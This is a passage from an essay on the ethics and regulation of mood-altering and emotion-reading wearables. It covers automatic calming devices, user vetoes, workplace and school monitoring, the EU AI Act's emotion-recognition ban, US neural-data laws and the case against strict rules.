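Unhappiness doesn't reliably make people act. Kahane describes a man whose suffering after a bitter break-up or the loss of his job could stop him from dealing with his problems and make things worse. The Council's own report contains an even better counterexample. Sally had been unhappy for most of her life, and she changed her job and her private life only after a drug had made her less afraid.

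A mood device's effect on what people do probably depends on which feeling it reduces and by how much. Less fear might help a tenant confront her landlord, while less anger might make her give up. She might also still believe that the landlord is treating her badly after her anger has faded, and act on that belief. Researchers could study this by recording whether people who use a mood device are more or less likely to leave a bad job or settle a dispute. Without such evidence, it would be sensible to consider, before reducing a bad feeling, whether it is a reason to do something.

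### When the device acts on its own reading

In all these cases, a person decides to change a feeling and then takes a pill or puts on a headset. Some devices would leave part of that decision to software. Steinert and Friedrich describe an experimental system that estimates people's emotional state from their brain signals and plays music to calm an excited person or make a neutral one happy. They also imagine a flat whose lighting changes when its occupant is angry. They ask how much of the regulation the person still does in such cases.

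Kahane's chapter does not discuss automatic devices, but his argument has implications for them. If affective reasons matter, a device should reduce a bad feeling only when the feeling is unwarranted or excessive. Whether it is warranted depends on what has happened, which pulse and sweat don't reveal. Two women sitting at home might have the same fast pulse and the same rise in skin conductance, one because she has just heard that her brother is in intensive care and the other because she has noticed a harmless spider. A band that calmed both might help the woman who saw the spider but do a disservice to the other, whose distress is warranted.

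Better emotion recognition would not solve this problem, because even a perfect sensor that detected fear in both women would not show that one of them had good reason to be afraid.

How serious this problem is depends on how well the device works. A vibrating wristband will hardly stop anyone from fearing for a brother's life, but a device that could remove fear within seconds would. For people with frequent panic attacks, nearly all of the fear may be unwarranted, so a device that calmed them every time could be worthwhile even if it couldn't detect when their fear was justified. A hedonist would object to removing fear only where the fear was useful.

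The most natural reply is that the wearer can supply the context. Maria knows whether she is worried about her brother or a spider, and she can switch the band off. Steinert and Friedrich suggest considering a veto for users of devices that act on brain signals. *Soft Robotic Technological Probe for Speculative Fashion Futures* (2025), a study of robotic clothing, warns that automatic responses to body signals may not suit complex social situations. It similarly suggests letting wearers override them, for example with a subtle gesture.

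*Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) gives a more theoretical argument for leaving the final interpretation to the wearer. When many people label the same emotional expression, they disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from asking too few people, but some would remain however many were asked. An AI system can give one label with high confidence without capturing that remaining ambiguity. Inoshita adds the premise that a system should not make the final interpretation of something it can't recover, and concludes that the person who has the emotion should make it.

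Disagreement among outsiders doesn't show that the person is right, though. The stronger part of the argument is that people usually know far more than outsiders about what has happened to them, but they can still misjudge it. A depressed person may be certain that they deserve to feel guilty, and a jealous person may be certain that they have been betrayed.

A veto is also weak because the device changes the state of mind in which the wearer must decide whether to object. If the band has already calmed Maria, she may no longer feel the worry that would have made her object. Having the band ask before it acts would be better, but people who have just had terrible news will not want to answer a prompt on their wrist.

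Maria could instead set rules in advance. When she is calm, she might decide that her fear of presentations is excessive and allow the band to act only in the hour before one. She would already have judged the feeling herself, and the sensor would only determine when in that hour the band acts. Such a rule seems no more alien to her than asking a friend to nudge her when she talks too fast. It also addresses part of Steinert and Friedrich's concern that people will stop reflecting on their emotions, because she has to reflect on hers to write the rule.

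An AI system with access to Maria's messages and calendar might well work out that her brother is in hospital, so the limit applies only to devices that rely on body signals. But Maria would have to give up a great deal of privacy, and the system would still need some standard for how much fear is appropriate.

There is little evidence about how people experience automatic regulation of their feelings, and most of it concerns brain implants. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. One thought automatic control might be more troubling for mood than for tremor, because patients see a tremor as a malfunction but mood as part of who they are. *Using brain-computer interfaces* describes a study of 15 people whose implants did not adjust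 themselves. Some welcomed the idea of one that did, and others feared it would distort their sense of self.

*Losing Meaning* reports that some patients have described feeling "like a robot" after ordinary brain stimulation, but that researchers dispute how much the treatment changes personality. A wristband is much less intrusive, and its wearer can take it off. But a band that worked well could cause a milder form of the same unease. The wearer might not know whether she was calm because the danger had passed or because the band had started to vibrate.

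Rules set in advance cover only the situations the wearer has foreseen. A death, a diagnosis or a betrayal usually comes without warning, and strong feelings are especially likely to be warranted then. An automatic device should therefore do nothing when a reading is high and no rule applies, unless the wearer asks for help.

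## Who may read or alter another person's feelings

Maria can decide what her own band may do. The decision is no longer hers alone when an employer, an insurer or a school sees the readings or controls the device. One objection to letting them do so takes the form of a dilemma:

1. An emotion recognition system is either inaccurate or accurate.
2. If it is inaccurate, others judge people on false readings.
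3. If it is accurate, it exposes feelings that people chose not to share.
4. So it wrongs people either way.

Real systems expose some people's feelings and misjudge other people's at the same time. Suppose an employer gives 400 people the stress-detecting watch from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and 20 of them are stressed at a given moment. The watch flags 17 of those 20 and wrongly flags 57 of the other 380. A manager sees 74 names and cannot tell which 17 people are stressed. A perfectly accurate watch would expose all 20 stressed people, though it would misjudge nobody.

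A false reading can also lead people to disclose private information. Someone whom the watch wrongly lists as stressed may have to explain a fast pulse by revealing, for example, a pregnancy, which Firstbeat includes among its "stress factors".

The dilemma is weaker in one respect than it looks, because its second premise matters only if somebody acts on the reading, and its third only if the person had a good claim to keep the feeling private and did not freely agree to share it. Safety, consent or medical need might therefore justify some uses.

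### A driver, an employee and a pupil

A monitor in a lorry might sound an alarm when the driver seems to be falling asleep. A sleeping driver can kill people who never agreed to the risk, so the driver has only a weak claim to keep sleepiness private. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a short break. Safety therefore justifies the monitor if it works. A monitor that misses half of all sleepy drivers could make driving more dangerous by reassuring them.

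The haulage firm needs a separate justification if it uses the readings to decide who gets a bonus or adds a score for irritability. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, call this kind of expansion "function creep" and cite digital surveillance as an example.

When an employer offers a free wellness band and looks at the scores, employees may not feel free to refuse, because their boss decides on their promotion. That pressure may undermine the consent the employer would probably cite to justify the practice. Colleagues' choices can add to the pressure. Relaxed people have the least to lose by sharing their scores, so they may sign up first. Once 350 of 400 employees have joined, a manager may suspect that the remaining 50 have something to hide, which gives the calmest of those 50 a reason to join too.

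Consent also doesn't improve accuracy, so Maria's manager could still draw a false conclusion from a score she agreed to share. Her consent would be more convincing if she could stop sharing without anyone noticing, and the simplest way to allow that is to send the readings only to her.

Consent is weaker still when a pupil wears a headband that rates attention, because the parents can agree but the teacher watches the child. Medical need can justify some devices at school, such as a wristband that alerts the teacher to an epileptic pupil's seizure in time to help, but it does not justify rating the attention of the whole class. Even when a child has a diagnosis, the teacher does not always need to see the data. The Anxiety Meter, for example, alerted the autistic children themselves.

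### Wearables in schools and workplaces

Researchers have already tried such devices on pupils. *Artificial Intelligence for the Analysis of Biometric Data from Wearables in Education* (Meini, Bachi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 studies, in which researchers most often tried to detect stress or attention. In one, 52 secondary school pupils in Hong Kong wore Fitbits at school for a week and were encouraged to wear them at home too. They also reported their learning activities in an app. In another, 18 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Chongqing wore a wristband and EEG sensors while they watched a teaching video. The best program recognised their attention level with 76% accuracy.

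Those were research trials, but in 2019 a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, had pupils wear EEG headbands from the company BrainCo in ordinary lessons. The headbands sent attention ratings to the teacher. The local authorities suspended their use after public criticism. Attention isn't an emotion, but the relation between teacher and pupil would be the same if the headbands were said to detect emotions.

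Meini and colleagues are fairly relaxed about the risks, partly because teachers can disregard any result they find unreasonable. That safeguard seems weak, because participants in the experiment by Hollis and colleagues deferred to a device about their own emotions, and a teacher knows much less about what a pupil is feeling. A low score for a child who looks bored will seem reasonable, even if the child is listening.

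DIGI-ME, the project behind the review, plans a dashboard where career mentors and researchers can follow students' profiles, including data from wearable sensors. A mentor could use the data to help a student who is tense in every presentation, or to steer the student away from jobs that involve presentations.

*The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Global Workplace Law and Policy, 2025) describes workplace tools that estimate attention from brain data or stress from other bodily signals. It reports that scholars, policymakers and civil society groups have criticised emotion recognition for lacking a scientific basis.

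### How people see data about their emotions

Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 American adults in depth for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*. The participants saw emotions as more intimate than other personal data, and one compared emotional data to "therapist notes". Many found emotion recognition invasive and scary. Some said their discomfort depended on what it was used for, but for others the purpose made no difference. Many expected to post less, or more vaguely, if a platform analysed their emotions.

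The sample was small and mostly college-educated, with few men, and several participants already worried about privacy. But the researchers chose people who had posted about emotional experiences, so they were not especially secretive. They also had more control over what they posted than anyone has over their pulse in a meeting.

A British survey by Andrew McStay, which Andalibi and Buss cite, also found discomfort with emotion recognition. About 51% of respondents were uncomfortable with it, 31% were comfortable if the data was anonymous, and only 8% were comfortable with data linked to them personally. An employer whose dashboard shows names therefore can't assume that most employees would freely agree to it, though discomfort doesn't prove that a practice is wrong.

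### Mental privacy and mental integrity

Mental privacy is a person's control over what others learn about their mind. An employer who receives a worker's EEG data threatens it. Mental integrity is the protection of the mind against unwanted interference, which an employer threatens by controlling the current that a worker's headset delivers.

Bublitz and colleagues find protections for mental privacy and mental integrity in existing human rights law. They argue that the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects brain data and whatever others can infer from it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to mental integrity, though they admit its exact limits are still unclear.

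A false reading is hard to treat as a violation of mental privacy. If a band wrongly reports that Maria is angry, her employer has learned nothing true about her mind. The employer has still tried to read her feelings, but the main wrong seems to be that it judges her unfairly. A right to mental privacy alone would therefore not deal with both sides of the dilemma.

Mental integrity is harder to define, because people constantly change one another's feelings by praising, complaining or telling jokes. Bublitz and colleagues point out that brain stimulation, unlike a joke, bypasses the senses, which leaves people with much less control over its effects. But some troubling influences do act through the senses. If Maria's employer made her band vibrate to calm her just before announcing a pay cut, most people would object, even though she would feel the vibration like any other touch. A better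 test is probably whether she knows about the influence and can easily refuse or stop it.

Reading and altering also overlap in practice, since telling people that they are stressed can change how they feel.

### What the EU's AI Act says

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on emotion recognition, and they mainly concern reading emotions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describes an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. An explanatory recital in the Act lists anger, shame and amusement among its examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect tiredness in professional drivers to prevent accidents. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk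 AI under the EU AI Act* describes the same exclusion in the Commission's guidance. A lorry driver's fatigue monitor is therefore outside these rules unless it also infers emotions such as irritability.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban on the grounds that the expression of emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person, and that the technology has three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The evidence on wearables supports all three. For example, fear and anger raise the heart rate by about the same amount, and programs do much worse on new people and datasets.

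The recital also calls these systems intrusive and refers to the imbalance of power at work and in education. These reasons for the ban would still apply if the technology became accurate.

The ban leaves many uses legal, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* emphasises. The ban would not cover an insurer that offered a discount to customers who shared their stress scores, although customers who need the discount may not feel very free to refuse. *Ethical and legal considerations of mood enhancement technology* says that the use of mood data by insurers and employers could lead to coercion and discrimination.

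Emotion recognition systems that are not banned count as "high-risk". Their makers will have to manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and allow human oversight. heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 put smartwatch software in this category if it detects feelings from data such as heart rate. A watch that sorts its wearer's emotions into twelve states seems to qualify, even if only the wearer sees the results.

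Finally, organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, including children, that it is in use, no later than when they are first exposed. The European Commission gives the example of a pop-up shown before a computer game that records players' faces to capture their emotions. The duty also applies when an organisation analyses recordings later. It does not apply to people who use a system privately, so Maria has no duty when she checks her own watch. The AI Act does not require an organisation to explain why it uses the system, though data protection law may. Telling people does not make a banned use legal.

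These rules do not all apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Rule | Applies from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Requirements for high-risk emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in force |

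The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A company can therefore sell a watch that names emotions to private customers in the EU for another year without meeting these requirements.

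### A stress score on a company watch

Suppose a European company gives its employees watches and managers can see each person's stress score. Whether the ban applies depends on several questions.

1. *Does an AI system produce the score?* The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. Firstbeat's published method reads rather like a set of such rules, but the full formula is secret. A score from a trained classifier would clearly count.
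2. *Does the score use biometric data?* It does, because it relies on heart rate.
3. *Does it infer an emotion?* The company could say that the score measures bodily activation, as Garmin does. But if managers use it to find out who feels under pressure, they are using it to infer a feeling.
4. *Does an exception apply?* Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the Commission reads the medical exception narrowly. It does not cover general wellbeing, so a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains banned.

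The third question is the most open, but the European Commission has largely answered it. Its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that health and safety do not justify general monitoring of stress levels at work, which suggests that the ban can cover stress scores. The company's scheme is therefore very probably illegal if an AI system calculates the score. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

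Small changes to the scheme make the answer less certain. If managers see only an average for each team, they learn less about individuals, but the system still has to infer each person's stress to calculate it. If the company gives employees the watches as a perk and only the wearers see their scores, the main reason for the ban no longer applies, because nobody gains power over them. The Act doesn't clearly exempt this case, but it would be strange to punish an employer for giving employees a watch they could legally buy and wear to the same office.

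The ban would not stop the employer from calming Maria before announcing a pay cut if a manager, rather than a sensor, triggered the band's vibrations, because the band would then infer nothing. The Act separately bans manipulative AI techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and a band that a manager controls directly may not use AI at all. The Act therefore protects people at work better from having their feelings read than from having them altered.

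### Neural data laws in US states

Several US states have instead added neural data, meaning data from measuring the nervous system, to their privacy laws. Their definitions differ in ways that matter for wearables:

| State and year of law | Activity covered | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Only data for identifying people |
| California, 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Not data inferred from non-neural information |
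| Montana, 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Not "downstream" physical effects, such as breathing rate |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Brain and spinal cord only | Not other nerves |

The laws of California, Montana and Connecticut cover an EEG headband, but Colorado's may not if the company uses the data only to estimate mood. A stress score based on pulse is probably outside all four definitions, because pulse is a physical effect of several things, including nervous activity. Skin conductance is less clear, because the sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands. A lawyer could argue either that a wristband measures the activity of those nerves or that it measures only sweat.

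These laws can therefore protect a mood that a company infers from a headband but not the same mood inferred from a watch. This difference is hard to justify, because the wearer's concern is what others conclude about them. On present evidence, EEG is also not clearly better than a watch's sensors at revealing emotions.

Colorado generally requires consent before a company uses sensitive data, while California lets people limit its use. California's privacy law covers employees, but Colorado's and Connecticut's mostly don't cover people in their role as employees, so they would do little to restrict a company wellness band. The AI Act is stricter because it bans employers from using such a band to infer emotions, even if the employee agrees.

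### UNESCO and the proposal for a moratorium

In November 2025 UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It advises against non-therapeutic use on children and young people, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. It also calls for explicit consent and transparency. Unlike the four state laws, it addresses other kinds of data that reveal mental states, so it is more relevant to watches. But it is not binding, and governments have to turn it into law themselves. According to Bublitz and colleagues, the negotiators could not agree on the use of neurotechnology for enhancement.

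Bublitz and colleagues want binding rules and make three proposals:

- Companies should have to test risky devices for harmful effects on the mind before selling them, in what the paper calls a Mental Impact Assessment.
- Until such a test exists and other ethical problems are resolved, nobody should sell brain implants for non-medical use.
- Non-medical implants for children should be illegal.

The assessment would look for subtle changes in thought and feeling under realistic conditions, partly through detailed interviews with users. Monitoring would continue after a product went on sale, because some effects appear only when very many people use it. The researchers suggest public funding, because otherwise only large companies might be able to afford the tests.

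Supporters of a moratorium on selling brain implants to healthy people compare the implants to smartphones, which spread long before anyone understood their effects on the mind. The comparison supports early testing better than a ban on sales, since many people would say that smartphones have been worth having. A stronger argument for the moratorium is that waiting would do little harm, because healthy people have no pressing need for a brain implant and medical research could continue.

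That argument doesn't apply to wristbands and headbands, which people can take off, and the moratorium would not cover them. But the assessment might suit them. Bublitz and colleagues say it could extend to other digital technologies, and a maker of stress-tracking watches could use it to check whether months of alerts make anxious people more anxious.

They also write that, as far as they know, no country has special rules for non-medical devices that only read from the brain. That seems too strong, because the AI Act's emotion rules apply to a headband that infers feelings with AI, and several US states had already protected neural data when the paper appeared.

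### The case against strict rules

Strict rules, such as requiring each product to pass expensive tests first, could delay some useful tools or keep them from people altogether. Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril in wellness neurotech* describes earbuds with EEG sensors that can warn of an increased risk of epileptic seizures, and headbands that allow sleep studies at home, which helps because many patients sleep badly in a clinic. It suggests that long recordings from many users might one day reveal early signs of neurological or psychiatric illness.

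The EU put non-medical devices that stimulate the brain from outside the head in its highest risk class for medical devices. Bublitz and colleagues report that the classification also affected research equipment and drew fierce criticism from neuroscientists. They treat it as a warning, although they favour strict rules for implants.

However, the benefits are often uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations examined 51 companies that sell neurotechnology for wellness. Only 17 cited evidence about their own device, and 19 cited no evidence of any kind. Most of the promised benefits also go to wearers and their doctors, so a rule that stops managers and teachers from seeing the data would remove few of them.

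The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work is hardest to defend in the case of burnout. A nurse close to collapse might be glad if her employer noticed in time and gave her fewer night shifts, but the ban rules out using AI to detect this, even if she asked for it. She can still use her own watch and tell her manager what she chooses, but people who are burning out don't always notice or dare to say so. If a device could detect burnout reliably, the ban would deprive some workers of help. But no wearable has been shown to do so, and an employer can already look at the rota or ask her.

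Critics can also object that the legal categories are vague. The AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state and stress as something closer to an emotion, but a person worn out by months of pressure has both. A company could replace the stress score it shows managers with Garmin's Body Battery, on the grounds that Body Battery measures tiredness. Body Battery matched students' own reports somewhat better than the stress score did, so the company might comply with the ban while giving managers more revealing information.

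This is a good reason to change what the rule covers, but not to abandon it. Lawmakers could avoid defining emotion by limiting who may see continuous data from an employee's body, whatever the score is called, with exceptions for specific dangers. The lorry driver's alarm would still be legal under this rule, and renaming the stress score would no longer get around it.
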